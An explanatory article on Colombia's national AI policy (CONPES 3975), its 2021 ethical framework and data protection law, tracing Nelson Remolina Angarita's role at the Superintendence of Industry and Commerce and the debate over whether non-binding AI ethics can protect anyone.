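# Nelson Remolina Angarita on Colombia's national AI policy and ethics framework

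## Who Remolina is and what legal force the policy documents have

Nelson Remolina Angarita is a Colombian law professor at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá who specialises in data protection. From October 2018 to March 2022 he ran the data protection branch of the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which also handles competition and consumer protection. In those years the Colombian government issued two national texts on artificial intelligence: CONPES 3975, a digital and AI policy approved in November 2019, and an ethical framework that the Presidency published in 2021. A second national policy, CONPES 4144, followed in February 2025, when Remolina was back at the university. None of the three is a statute, but Colombia's data protection statute, Law 1581 of 2012, applies to AI systems that use personal data. Much of the argument over Colombian AI policy is about whether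 ethical principles protect anyone when no authority can enforce them.

Remolina was an academic before he joined the regulator. He and other specialists set up the GECTI, a research group on the internet, electronic commerce, telecommunications and computing. Universidad de los Andes' *Grupo de Estudios en internet Comercio electrónico, Telecomunicaciones e Informática* dates its founding to 5 October 2001. In 2008 he founded the Observatorio Ciro Angarita Barón, which follows data protection in Colombia. Universidad de los Andes also says that he spent 17 years on the full-time faculty before the government post and won a 2014 research prize from the Spanish data protection agency.

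Remolina took office on 23 October 2018. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's announcement, *Superintendente de Industria y Comercio posesiona a los seis Superintendentes Delegados* (2018), lists him among the six Delegates whom Superintendent Andrés Barreto González swore in that afternoon. Remolina had applied to be Superintendent himself, through a public call by the Presidency. His last day was 31 March 2022, according to the university.

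A Delegate ranks below the Superintendent, and Decree 4886 of 2011 divides the work between them, according to a memorandum between the SIC and its Spanish counterpart published by AEPD (2021). The Superintendent advises the government and helps form data protection policy. The Delegate's office ensures that people comply with data protection law and proposes new provisions.

After leaving, Remolina directed the law faculty's postgraduate school from June 2022 to December 2023, and he has directed the master's programme in law, technology and digital society since January 2025, according to *Nelson Remolina Angarita*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org. An undated event page from Universidad de los Andes confirms that he directed the master's programme but gives no starting date, so the profile is the only source for January 2025.

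### What a CONPES document is, and whom it obliges

CONPES is the National Council for Economic and Social Policy, and the papers it approves are also called CONPES. Under the Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Decreto 1869* (2017), the council advises the national government on economic and social development. Ministers and the director of the National Planning Department vote. Heads of other administrative departments vote when the matter concerns their work, and the government can invite guests who speak but do not vote. Superintendents have no vote, so neither Barreto nor Remolina voted on CONPES 3975.

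A policy document starts with a reasoned request from at least one council member. The Planning Department then coordinates the drafting with the bodies concerned, and the council approves the text by half the voting members plus one. Every policy document has an action and follow-up plan that lists each action with a responsible body, a deadline, variables for tracking progress and a sum of money. These sums are "indicative" under the decree, so they estimate the cost of an action but don't secure the funds. The responsible bodies report twice a year, with cut-off dates of 30 June and 31 December, and must disclose anything that might prevent them from completing their actions. The decree sets no penalty for a body that misses its target.

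Whatever obligation a CONPES document creates therefore falls on the ministries and agencies that took on tasks in it. A bank that scores loan applicants with an algorithm has no duties under the document, and the applicants get no rights from it.

If a plan gives a ministry until December to issue a guide on algorithms and the ministry misses the deadline, a citizen may be unable to force it to act through the action for compliance. This action lets anyone ask a judge to order an authority to do its duty, but the Consejo de Estado, Colombia's highest administrative court, describes it as a way to enforce laws, other norms with the material force of law, and administrative acts. A recommendation in a policy paper does not appear to be any of these.

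A suit to annul the document faces a similar obstacle. In February 2020 the Consejo de Estado decided a suit by a citizen, Jairo José Arenas Romero, against health ministry instructions on how insurers should document claims for treatments outside the public plan. In a 2014 ruling, the same section of the court had treated every exercise of the administrative function as open to review. The judges dropped that position, partly because it would invite more and more lawsuits, and held that only decisions capable of producing binding legal effects can go to trial. The ministry had only explained how to fill in forms, so the judges declined to rule on the merits.

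Neither case involved a CONPES document, so the conclusion that a citizen cannot sue on one is an inference from the general tests. The inference seems safe for a paper that sets goals and assigns tasks, but less safe for one that contains a decision about someone's legal position, because the 2020 test depends on a text's effects, not its title. In other fields, the council does more than set goals and assign tasks. Decree 1869 also makes it responsible for authorisations for public borrowing and decisions on public-private partnerships.

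That mixture probably explains some of the disagreement among scholars. Medina González (2016), in *La presencia del soft law en el derecho administrativo colombiano*, classes CONPES documents as soft law, issued by a council that makes recommendations without imposing obligations. The thesis argues that they carry more weight in practice than this label implies, affecting taxation, transport and state concessions and at times displacing the ordinary sources of law. Yet it also describes poor follow-through, with high turnover among senior officials and weak evaluation of results. Herrera-Kit and Centeno (2024), in *Conpes e instrumentos de política en la planeación de Colombia*, analysed 20 of the council's documents and found that legal norms play a large part in Colombian planning. They leave open how far a policy binds without such a norm behind it. For an AI policy that mostly assigns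 tasks to ministries, the view that CONPES documents recommend without obliging is better supported.

### Soft law and binding rules

Soft law consists of principles, guides and recommendations that carry no legal sanction. The 2021 ethical framework is an example. In its guide to AI regulation in Colombia, the law firm CMS lists the framework as non-binding guidelines on matters such as transparency and human oversight, and finds no dedicated AI statute in force. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law by doing so, although the same conduct may violate a binding rule.

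Binding rules are statutes, decrees and official instructions that an authority or a court can enforce. One example covering AI is *Circular 2 de 2024* (2024) from the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), which Superintendent Cielo Elainné Rusinque Urrego signed that August, more than two years after Remolina left the agency. It instructs anyone whose AI system is likely to put people's data rights at high risk to carry out a privacy impact assessment before designing the system. The assessment is a written study of the planned data processing, its risks and the measures to reduce them. The SIC can demand it because Law 1581 lets the agency issue instructions.

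Even so, not everything in the circular is mandatory. The SIC mentions differential privacy, a set of mathematical techniques for analysing data without revealing anything about particular individuals, as one way to build data protection into a system, but developers may choose another. The impact assessment, however, is mandatory where the risk is high.

### Law 1581 and where its sanctions stop

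Congreso de Colombia's *Ley Estatutaria 1581 de 2012* (2012) is a statutory law, a category that Colombia reserves for fundamental rights. The Constitutional Court reviews such laws before they take effect. Article 1 ties the law to everyone's constitutional right to know, update and correct information held about them in databases and files. Article 2 applies it to personal data in any database that public or private bodies can process, if the processing happens in Colombia or if international rules make Colombian law apply to a foreign organisation. The exceptions include files kept purely for household use, national security and intelligence databases, journalism, and the credit data covered by Law 1266 of 2008.

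Law 1581 applies to AI even though it has no chapter on it. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's 2024 circular quotes Constitutional Court judgment T-323 of the same year, in which the judges read both data laws as neutral about technology, so any AI system has to comply with them. Law 1581 covers only personal data, however, and does not protect people harmed by a system that processes no information about identifiable individuals.

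Under article 21, the SIC can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and can order any measures needed to make the right effective. It can also temporarily block data when there is a definite risk to someone's fundamental rights. An individual must raise the matter with the organisation before complaining to the SIC. This procedure still offers far more than a CONPES document does, because it leads to an authority with power over the organisation.

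Article 23 contains the sanctions:

- fines of up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages, which the SIC can repeat for as long as the breach continues;
- suspension of the data processing for up to six months, with a list of corrections to make;
- temporary closure of the processing operation if the organisation has not made those corrections when the suspension ends;
- immediate and permanent closure of an operation that processes sensitive data, such as data on health or political views.

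At the minimum wage of 2019, the year of CONPES 3975, the maximum for a single fine was about 1.66 billion pesos, or roughly half a million US dollars. That is a serious sum for a Colombian company of ordinary size. It is small for a global platform, and an order to stop processing data may well be a greater threat to such a company.

The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) was imposing sanctions long before Remolina arrived. The agency counts 432 sanctions from 2010 through 2013, worth about 7.7 billion pesos in total, in its 2018 slides *La privacidad en el contexto nacional*. Many of them predate Law 1581, which became law in October 2012.

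A closing paragraph of article 23 limits these sanctions to private parties. When the SIC finds that a public authority may have broken the law, it must send the case to the Procuraduría General de la Nación, the office that disciplines public officials, which then investigates. The SIC therefore cannot fine a ministry or shut down its database under article 23. Its power under article 21 to order corrective measures has no such exception for the state.

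This gap matters for AI policy because the state uses AI as well as regulating it. The same data principles protect a citizen harmed by a public agency's algorithm and a customer of a bank, but enforcement against the agency is weaker and a different institution handles it.

### Demonstrated accountability

Demonstrated accountability ("responsabilidad demostrada"), which comes up repeatedly in the dispute over AI ethics, is a legal duty in Colombia, though it can sound like a corporate promise. Its basis is article 2.2.2.25.6.1 of Decree 1074 of 2015, which the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) quotes in the 2024 circular. Organisations that decide how to process personal data must be able to show the SIC, when it asks, that they have taken appropriate and effective measures to meet their obligations under Law 1581 and the decree. Law 1266 imposes a parallel duty for credit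 and financial data and also requires the measures to be verifiable.

A company that signs a voluntary pledge on responsible AI chooses what to promise and usually decides what counts as keeping the promise. Under the decree, the statute sets the obligations, and the company must prove that it meets them when the SIC asks. A privacy policy that nobody in the company follows would satisfy many pledges but not the decree, which requires effective measures. A private company that cannot show such measures risks sanctions under article 23.

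The SIC treats privacy by design and by default as one way to meet the duty. Privacy by design means building data protection into a system before it receives any data, and privacy by default means making the protective setting the standard one. Both are also recommended as ethical practices, without legal force. In Colombia they gain legal force when the SIC asks a company to prove that it complies with the statute and the company has to point to what it built.

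### What the record can show about Remolina

The kind of evidence available on Remolina changes on 31 March 2022. For the three and a half years before, it consists mainly of SIC guides, instructions and decisions. These are good evidence of what the data protection branch did under his direction, and the ones he signed also show positions for which he took official responsibility. They are poor evidence of his private opinions, because a Delegate works within a legal mandate and under a Superintendent, and an agency guide doesn't show which passages Remolina argued for and which he merely accepted.

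From April 2022, Remolina speaks for himself in signed writings and public appearances. A 2024 article is evidence of what he thought in 2024, but it shows how he viewed CONPES 3975 in 2019 only if he addresses that in the article. Event programmes provide even less evidence. The university page listing Remolina's talk on transparency and explainability in AI-assisted decisions about human beings gives its subject but not his argument. Juan David Gutiérrez, a public policy scholar and fellow GECTI member, appears on the same programme with a talk on AI regulation worldwide, and Gutiérrez's positions are not Remolina's either.

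Some of the material predates Remolina's post at the SIC. The observatory's website, hosted by Universidad de los Andes, carries a signed Remolina piece from January 2017 on free expression and insults on social networks. It also lists a 2018 guide on demonstrated accountability in international data transfers, published by GECTI, the research group he founded. Remolina was therefore probably interested in accountability before he joined the SIC, but a group's guide on data transfers does not establish what he thought about AI ethics.

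Readers can thus attribute a view on the AI policy or the ethical framework to Remolina if he signed a statement of it, and should otherwise attribute it to the SIC. Both texts appeared while he was in office, but neither that nor the lack of a public objection from a serving official is evidence that he approved of them.

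## 2019 to 2021: the AI policy and the data protection authority's response

The SIC began work on personal data in AI on 18 March 2019, according to its *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects* (2021). The National Council for Economic and Social Policy approved Colombia's AI policy, CONPES 3975, nearly eight months later, on 8 November. The council mainly wanted to create a market for AI. The SIC, which had to rely on Law 1581, wanted companies to think about personal data before they built anything.

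### A policy for an AI market

CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) has four objectives. The first three are to reduce barriers to digital technology, increase innovation and train workers better, and the last concerns AI. Its drafters, from the National Planning Department, the ICT ministry and the Presidency, made a largely economic case. Colombia had fallen from 49th place in 2014 to 58th of 63 countries in 2019 in a ranking of digital competitiveness. They cited an estimate that AI could bring GDP growth of at least 4.5% a year for a decade, and warned that workers in routine jobs lacked the skills to move into other work.

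The council defined AI as a field of computing that tries to solve cognitive problems commonly associated with human intelligence, or with other beings that can adapt to changing situations. It described the field as based on computer systems, data and algorithms. The definition describes a discipline, so it is little help in deciding whether a particular credit-scoring program counts as AI. That would be a serious flaw in a statute, but it matters less here because no company's duties depend on the answer.

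Fourteen principles follow, most of them about the market and the people needed for it. The first is to create a Colombian AI market, and the second is to prioritize innovations that create markets. Later ones cover universities, foreign experts and the state as a major user of AI. Under the sixth, AI should reach poor and rural Colombians.

Under the third principle, any rule that affects AI must come with evidence that the state needs to intervene. The council also wanted a cost-benefit analysis. Whoever wants a rule must therefore show that it is needed, which could be hard if the evidence of harm is in the records of the companies that use the systems. The fourth principle favours regulatory experiments and risk-based governance.

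The fifth calls for easier access to data and the removal of "unnecessary and unjustified" barriers for developers. It also requires data protection rules to guarantee citizens' rights within a framework of risk management. The seventh recognises ethical problems such as discrimination, opacity and loss of privacy, and leaves the government to work out its ethical principles with companies and academics.

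### Tasks, deadlines and money

CONPES turned the AI objective into 20 actions, plus one on forecasting other digital technologies. The ones closest to regulation and public protection are these:

| Responsible body | Task | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ICT ministry and Presidency | Design an ethical framework for AI | January to November 2020 |
| ICT ministry with the Presidency | Write standards for inclusive AI systems | February 2020 to December 2021 |
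| Planning Department and Presidency | Draw up a cybersecurity policy that also protects users of AI | November 2019 to March 2020 |
| Presidency | Help supervisory agencies to set up AI sandboxes | January 2020 to December 2022 |
| Planning Department | Report on regulation that affects the AI market | February to December 2020 |
| ICT ministry with the SIC | Define guidelines for data trusts or data commons | February to December 2020 |
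| Labour ministry | Study the effect of AI on employment | November 2019 to December 2020 |

The council required the ethical framework to follow the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and to cover the ethics of data, of algorithms and of the people who build and use them. At a minimum, the framework had to address justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and the role of human rights, and provide "specific and concrete mechanisms" for complying with each principle. This last requirement is a useful test for the text that the Presidency published in 2021.

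A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, temporary space in which companies try out projects with a regulator's guidance. The council tasked the Presidency with providing the technical help on sandboxes listed above and with coordinating, by December 2021, test environments in sectors sensitive to regulation, such as finance, health and farming.

The SIC had a small role in the policy. Its one AI task was to work with the ICT ministry on data trusts and data commons, arrangements for holding and sharing data on behalf of a group. It was also among the agencies with judicial functions that had to digitise their case files. A directorate of the commerce ministry, rather than the SIC, was assigned the data protection contribution to the report on regulation.

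The policy's total estimated cost was 121,619 million pesos, about 37 million US dollars at the time. The two largest shares, for the education and ICT ministries, make up almost 79% of it. The SIC has no line in the budget table. The table lists the commerce ministry and Colciencias, the state science agency, but assigns them no money, although Colciencias had to open a permanent funding line for AI research by June 2020. They may have planned to pay from their ordinary budgets. The council made the targets conditional on available funding.

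### What CONPES 3975 leaves out

The policy names no supervisor for AI and contains no sanctions or procedure for individuals. It gives a person denied a loan or a job by an algorithm no right to an explanation or human review. The council did not cite Law 1581, although that law already gave people rights over their data and a regulator to complain to.

The council could still have told a ministry to draft sanctions, and one of its requests left room for them. It asked the ICT ministry to propose legal texts on new business models and technologies, including AI, by June 2021. The texts had to address risks as well as opportunities, but the council mentioned comments only from the private sector.

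The report on regulation reveals more about CONPES's priorities. CONPES asked the Planning Department to find out whether existing rules were holding back the AI market and how to improve them, but it asked nobody to find out where those rules left people unprotected. It acknowledged AI's risks, including deeper inequality, but planned to deal with them through studies, standards and ethics.

### The SIC's work with other data protection authorities

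Remolina Angarita (2022), in *Tratamiento de datos personales e inteligencia artificial*, put the date 18 March 2019 on a slide. The next slide has a question about how much priority people would give to a set of recommendations for creators of AI systems. (The talk took place on 28 January 2020, and 2022 is the year of the online file.) The SIC may have been consulting people on draft recommendations on 18 March 2019, but the slides do not establish that.

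Recommendations did follow three months later. On 21 June 2019 the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a group of data protection authorities known by its Spanish initials RIPD, approved general recommendations on personal data in AI. RIPD (2024) places the meeting in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico, and describes a companion document with more detailed guidance. A list published by JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, gives the ten recommendations:

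1. Comply with local data protection rules.
2. Carry out a data protection impact assessment.
3. Build in privacy, ethics and security by design and by default.
4. Put accountability into practice.
5. Set up suitable governance inside organisations that develop AI.
6. Adopt measures to uphold the data protection principles.
7. Respect people's rights over their data and give them effective ways to use those rights.
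8. Ensure that data are of good quality.
9. Use anonymisation tools.
10. Increase trust and transparency.

The first item matters for the dispute over soft law. Although the recommendations are not binding, the first is to obey binding rules, so a company that followed them could not treat ethics as an alternative to the statute.

The SIC says it "led and contributed to" the drafting of AI documents such as this one. The text was a collective work, and the SIC's account does not identify which recommendations came from the agency, let alone from Remolina. In 2019 the agency gave similar advice in three guides published in Colombia, on electronic commerce, marketing and international data transfers. All three recommend impact assessments and privacy, ethics and security by design. When the council approved CONPES 3975 that November, it cited the OECD's principles but did not mention the recommendations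 that the SIC had helped to write.

In October 2020 the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on accountability in AI, which appears in its *Adopted Resolutions*. The SIC says it helped draft and promote the resolution. Under the resolution, organisations should consider assessing the effects on human rights before they develop or use AI, test systems for accuracy, security and bias before putting them into service, and match their accountability measures to the risk. Digital Watch's *Global Privacy Assembly adopts resolution on AI and facial recognition technology* also lists transparency and auditability (the ability to inspect how a system works).

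According to CAIDP's *Privacy Commissioners Adopt Resolutions on AI, Facial Recognition*, the Assembly also urged governments to change data protection law so that the legal obligations on accountability in AI are clear. This differs from the council's third principle. The authorities, including the SIC, were asking for clearer law, while Colombia's policy put the burden on anyone who proposed a new rule. The two positions are compatible if the evidence for a rule is good. Still, the SIC was not content with voluntary ethics in these years.

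### The sandbox

The SIC published a first draft of its own AI sandbox on 4 November 2020. Citizens, public authorities, trade associations and companies sent 17 submissions with 77 comments, and the agency replied on 2 February 2021, according to the SIC's *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021). A presidential council on digital transformation contributed to the April 2021 version, but only the SIC could set the conditions and run the project.

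National and foreign companies could apply, and so could public bodies. A project had to meet all of these conditions:

- it used AI and would process personal data;
- it concerned electronic commerce, advertising or marketing;
- it was still at the design stage;
- the processing of personal data had not started.

The second condition limited the sandbox to projects in commerce or advertising, even for ministries. A bank's lending model or a hospital's diagnostic system would not qualify, so the sandbox would not have tested uses of AI in which a mistake could deny someone a loan or medical treatment. The SIC may have chosen commerce and advertising because it had published a guide on each in 2019.

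Applying was free. The SIC could choose one project, several or none, and would agree in writing on a work schedule and each side's responsibilities for any project it chose. Advice would start in July 2021, last at least a year and could be extended. Remolina's office would follow each project and send reports with feedback and recommendations.

The participants would begin with a privacy impact assessment and build its results into the design. In 2021 the SIC only suggested this assessment, but its 2024 circular made it compulsory for high-risk systems.

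The advice was not binding, and the SIC's *Newsletter, April* (2021) described it that way when announcing the project. Participants had to comply with data protection law throughout the project and afterwards, and the SIC kept all its own duties. Unlike sandboxes in which a regulator temporarily relaxes rules to see what happens, this one gave companies expert advice but no exemption.

Companies still had a legal reason to join, because a 2013 decree requires the SIC to consider a company's data protection measures when deciding on sanctions. A participant that had built good measures with the agency's help could cite them in its defence if something went wrong. But the decree doesn't guarantee a lower fine. A cautious company might also have hesitated to show an unfinished design to the authority that could later investigate it.

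The April text predates the selection of projects, so it cannot show which ones entered or what the advice changed. The SIC's *Newsletter, July* (2021) reports a nomination for the Global Privacy Assembly's innovation award, but that issue covers July to September, the first three months of the planned advice. In response to the award form's request for links on the initiative's impact or success, SIC (2021) supplied material that included a television programme and the English version of the sandbox document. The nomination is therefore evidence that other authorities found the idea interesting, not that it led to better products. A full year of advice from July 2021 would also have run past the end of Remolina's term.

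### A gap in Law 1581

The SIC began the sandbox document by admitting that Law 1581 does not incorporate privacy by design and by default. A company does not break the law merely by leaving data protection until the end of a project, but it does if it then misuses the data or fails in its duty of demonstrated accountability.

The agency worked around this by presenting privacy by design as one means of meeting that duty, and by pointing to article 21 of the same law, which lets it recommend changes to the rules as technology develops. One of the sandbox's stated objectives was to suggest such changes where necessary. However, the document contains no draft amendment, and a recommendation under article 21 has no effect until someone with the power to change the rules acts on it.

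### Trust, and Remolina's view of the policy

Remolina makes his clearest personal argument on AI from these years in the January 2020 slides. He calls personal data the currency of the digital economy and the backbone of business models, but also part of people's identity. He then sets out a legal duty to adopt measures that are appropriate, effective, useful, timely and demonstrable, followed by the impact assessment and privacy, ethics and security by design. Near the end he includes a line, credited to the 2019 Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey by a public relations firm, that building trust should be among every organisation's most important strategic priorities.

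The SIC used the same line in the sandbox document and explained the reasoning behind it. Trust is the expectation that one can count on the other party's word. Consumers need to feel that a technology gives them the security and privacy they need. A company that protects data from the design stage gives them evidence of its commitment, which makes data protection a commercial advantage as well as a cost.

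This is a sensible way to persuade a company that sells to the public, particularly in online shopping and advertising, where customers can go elsewhere, but it is much weaker where people have no choice. The file with Remolina Angarita's slides also includes a talk on crime prediction by Juan Sebastián Moreno Pabón of the data firm Quantil. If a model directs police to one neighbourhood, they record more crime there, and training the model on those records leads it to direct them there again. The residents are not customers, and the police lose no business when residents stop trusting the system. People may also wrongly trust a company whose data practices they have never seen.

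In Remolina's slides, trust comes after Law 1581's principles and the duty to prove compliance, so it reads as an extra reason to do what the law already requires, not a replacement for it.

Remolina's view of CONPES 3975 itself is harder to establish. He gave the talk less than three months after the council approved the policy, and the text of his slides cites Law 1581, its 2013 decree and a 1975 United Nations resolution on science, but not the policy. In 2021 the SIC described the sandbox as consistent with the policy's recommendations. This was mild approval of one part of the policy, from an agency carrying out a project that the policy encouraged, and it contains neither praise nor criticism from Remolina.

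## 2021: the ethical framework and the dispute over non-binding rules

CONPES 3975 gave the ICT ministry and the Presidency until November 2020 to design an ethical framework for AI. A discussion draft was ready that August. CAF, a Latin American development bank, had commissioned it for the Presidency from Armando Guío Español, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The text that the Presidency published in 2021 is by Guío Español, Elena Tamayo Uribe, Pablo Gómez Ayerbe and María Paula Mujica.

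### From discussion draft to published text

Guío Español (2020), in *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, proposed ten principles for public bodies and private companies alike:

1. Transparency: give full information about a system's design, operation and effects, except for business secrets.
2. Explanation: make that information understandable to the people affected.
3. Privacy: use personal information, and profile people, only with their authorisation.
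4. Human control: let people take the decisions, with the algorithm as a guide, until the technology matures in Colombia.
5. Security: avoid harm to people's physical and mental health.
6. Responsibility: hold designers, developers and deployers jointly liable for damage, unless the evidence shows that only one of them is responsible.
7. Non-discrimination: avoid results that harm a particular group or limit the rights of marginalised people.
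8. Inclusion: involve marginalised groups in designing and evaluating systems.
9. Children's rights: put the interests of children and adolescents first.
10. Social benefit: tie each system to a clear benefit for society.

The social benefit principle excludes very little, because Guío Español counted lower costs and higher productivity as benefits. Joint liability is far more demanding. A person harmed by a system would not have to work out which company in the chain made the mistake. But a discussion draft could only suggest joint liability, because it takes a statute or a court to make anyone liable.

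Guío Español added fifteen tools for putting the principles into practice. Some are checks on the system: algorithm assessments, audits, tests of legitimacy, risk management and design for reliability. Data cleaning, differential privacy, privacy impact assessments and personal data stores (services that let people control who uses their data) deal with the input data. Others, such as codes of conduct, ethics education, human rights programmes and governance models, are for the organisation. Staff also have a rule of thumb, which is to ask whether they would want a relative's data used the same way.

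The remaining tool, "intelligent explanation", requires an explanation only where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In an example Guío Español borrowed from the American researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, nobody needs an explanation of why a toaster has finished, but society may accept a less accurate credit-approval program if people can check it for discrimination.

Organisations could choose among the tools. Guío Español nevertheless wrote that two tests "must" come before any deployment in the country: a confusion matrix and an F1 score. A confusion matrix is a table that counts a program's correct and incorrect decisions of each kind. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 800 of them would repay it:

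| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Program approves | 720 | 40 |
| Program rejects | 80 | 160 |

Precision is the share of approved applicants who would repay, here 720/760, or about 0.95. Recall is the share of good applicants whom the program approves, 720/800, or 0.90. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.92

The program has turned away 80 people who would have repaid, even though its score looks good. The score would be the same if all 80 lived in one poor neighbourhood. Guío Español recommended monitoring errors by sex, race, age and other characteristics, which could reveal some such patterns. But he set no minimum score and named nobody to check the results, so the tests were called obligatory but could not be enforced.

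He thought an ethical debate would disrupt innovation less than regulation would, and would produce evidence that might justify regulation later. He expected the principles to start without a binding rule, but advised the government to constantly review whether a legal instrument was needed. He also wanted it to measure how the framework affected citizens' fundamental rights.

Ulrich Astaiza (2023), in *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*, quotes a passage in which the Presidency calls the published text a "non-obligatory guide" for AI in the national public sector. The text therefore no longer directly advises private companies, which Guío Español had included.

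The number of tools also fell. Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio count nine principles and eight tools in *The Colombian case*, but they cite a version dated 2020, so the published text may differ in detail. The missing principle may be no loss, since transparency and explanation overlap and would be easy to merge.

One of the eight tools, a national algorithm registry modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, is new and matters for enforcement. Every public body that uses AI should report its algorithms there and the steps it is taking to follow the principles. OECD's *Dashboard para la implementación de los Principios Éticos de IA* also lists a dashboard for following the principles. These are the kind of "specific and concrete mechanisms" that CONPES 3975 had demanded. They let outsiders see which bodies have reported, but a non-obligatory guide can't force a ministry to report a system it does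 not want to disclose.

President Iván Duque gave the principles more weight on 15 March 2021 by signing a separate document, Presidencia de la República's *Directiva Presidencial 03 de 2021* (2021). He instructed national executive bodies to follow ethical principles and recommendations in their AI projects, but did not name the framework. These bodies also had to tell citizens when and why they were introducing AI, manage risks such as discrimination, document their decisions and be able to show they had taken care. Duque only invited local governments, Congress and the courts to do the same. The directive contains no sanctions, but a ministry would find an instruction from the President harder to ignore than a guide.

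It is unclear whether any of this changed how public bodies behave. According to infojustice's *The deficiencies of Artificial Intelligence policies* (2023), the Duque government issued the framework without evaluating its impacts, although Guío Español had asked for such an evaluation. In February 2025, CONPES still found Colombia's capacity for ethical use of AI to be low (*Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2025).

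### Remolina and the framework

No public comment by Remolina on the framework, or on AI ethics codes in general, has turned up. Guío Español's draft doesn't name him. It recommends demonstrated accountability and privacy impact assessments, which the SIC was promoting at the time, but both were common in data protection work well beyond Colombia, so their inclusion isn't evidence that Remolina was involved.

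The closest record of his position is his talk of 28 January 2020, seven months before the draft. In the slides, he treats ethics as something to build into a product under an existing statute. That view is equally compatible with supporting a voluntary framework as a supplement to the law and with thinking it unnecessary.

### The case for soft law and the objections to it

The fullest defence of Colombia's approach is a paper on the framework by Víctor Manuel Muñoz and colleagues. Muñoz had reviewed the August draft, and two of his co-authors, Guío Español and Tamayo Uribe, had helped write the framework. They give three advantages of soft law: it is simpler to adopt than binding rules, it can adapt to technical change, and companies are less afraid to use AI when they don't face sanctions.

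Camacho Gutiérrez (2022), writing for the digital rights organisation Fundación Karisma, compared the public consultations on Colombia's AI documents with the government's own guide to consultation. She found them unproductive, because citizens could do little more than send written comments, and some participants said the experience discouraged them from taking part again. She also objected that the documents fit no recognised type of regulation, which leaves their legal effects uncertain. Guío Español had wanted the final framework to come from a democratic and inclusive process. A government that skips the procedure for making law needs to consult especially well, since there will be no parliamentary debate to make up for poor consultation.

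A non-binding framework cannot remove the fear of sanctions, because Law 1581 applies to a company's AI system whether or not the Presidency has published an ethics guide.

In a second paper, on regulation in developing countries, Muñoz, Tamayo Uribe and Guio Español (2021), in *The Colombian Case*, reason as follows:

1. AI has features that make it hard to regulate in the traditional way, with the government setting rules for business.
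2. Developing countries face economic constraints that make such regulation costlier for them.
3. Companies that regulate themselves do not protect the public adequately.
4. Developing countries should therefore choose "smart regulation", in which government, companies and others work together through instruments such as sandboxes.

They support the premise about the technology with four features. AI acts autonomously, so it is hard to establish who caused a harm. Outsiders can't see how it works, and the teams that build it are often spread over several countries. It also changes faster than other technologies, in directions nobody can predict.

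The difficulties are real, but each has a legal answer. Joint liability, which Guío Español himself had proposed, addresses uncertainty over who caused the harm. Demonstrated accountability addresses opacity by requiring the company to produce the evidence. A law can apply where a company uses a system on people in Colombia, wherever the system's programmers live. Ulrich Astaiza's definition of a defective algorithm, published in the law journal *DIXI*, helps with the speed of technical change. He calls an algorithm defective if it works as its creator intended but produces a result contrary to the Constitution or the law. Because his test concerns results, it would not go out of date with each new technique.

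The argument from speed is much stronger against rules that prescribe a technique, such as Guío Español's own obligatory tests. A confusion matrix works well for a program that approves or rejects applicants, but poorly for a chatbot that answers in free text.

Muñoz and colleagues argue that copying the European Union's data protection regulation would burden small local firms. They also argue that a country with its own strict rules might deter large technology companies, which could leave a small market rather than comply but would not leave the United States or the European Union. FEDe. Colombia's *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia* also argues against the AI bills in Congress, calling them over-inclusive and a possible burden on a fragile, young sector with few reported incidents.

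A global platform could plausibly leave, but a Colombian lender or subsidy office could not. The cost to small firms is a reason to scale duties to the risk, with little or no paperwork for a harmless system. The low number of reported incidents would be reassuring if organisations had to report them. Muñoz and colleagues also weaken their own case when they argue that people in developing countries are more exposed to disinformation, partly because they have less digital education and trust online content more. The state needs to do more to protect people who are less able to protect themselves.

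The defenders' most convincing argument is about self-regulation. Companies know their systems best, but their priorities differ from those of the people affected, and protecting consumers may hurt short-term revenue. Most large technology companies also come from rich countries and tend to write their rules for the public there. The authors conclude that governments are better placed to protect the public.

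Critics of soft law can use almost all of this, because a company that voluntarily adopts an ethics guide is also judging its own conduct. In the paper on the framework, Muñoz and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", in which principles multiply while unethical uses continue. They also cite a study by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, which found no evidence that a code of ethics changes software developers' decisions. As a remedy, they propose that public bodies adopt the framework first to make it credible to companies. That might work on companies that care about their reputation, but it gives no protection against the rest.

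Ulrich Astaiza wants Congress to pass a code of ethics for AI with penalties. His model is Law 1123 of 2007, the disciplinary code for lawyers, whose penalties range from a reprimand to loss of the right to practise. That law shows that ethical duties can be enforceable, but it is less helpful as a guide to designing a code for AI, because people who write software often don't have a professional licence that can be taken away. Congress would also have to decide whether to punish the programmer, the employer or the organisation that used the program.

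Ulrich Astaiza also overstates his case when he describes a total absence of rules that leaves the authorities unable to act. Defenders of the framework can fairly reply that Law 1581 already binds anyone who uses personal data in an AI system, and that the Constitution, which he quotes, binds everyone.

This reply answers the charge that AI in Colombia is not governed by law, but it does little to defend the framework. If protection comes from existing law, the voluntary principles add something only where they go further than that law, and nobody can enforce those parts.

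### One wrong rejection, at a lender and at a subsidy office

An online lender and a national housing subsidy office might each use a program to screen applicants, and both programs might reject a woman who should have qualified. Her file may contain a false record of an unpaid debt, or it may be accurate, but the programs give lower scores to everyone from her neighbourhood.

The August 2020 draft would have helped her most at the lender, because in it Guío Español recommended an explanation she could understand, a chance to correct her data and a person in charge of the decision. The 2021 text is for the public sector, so the lender can treat it as guidance for others.

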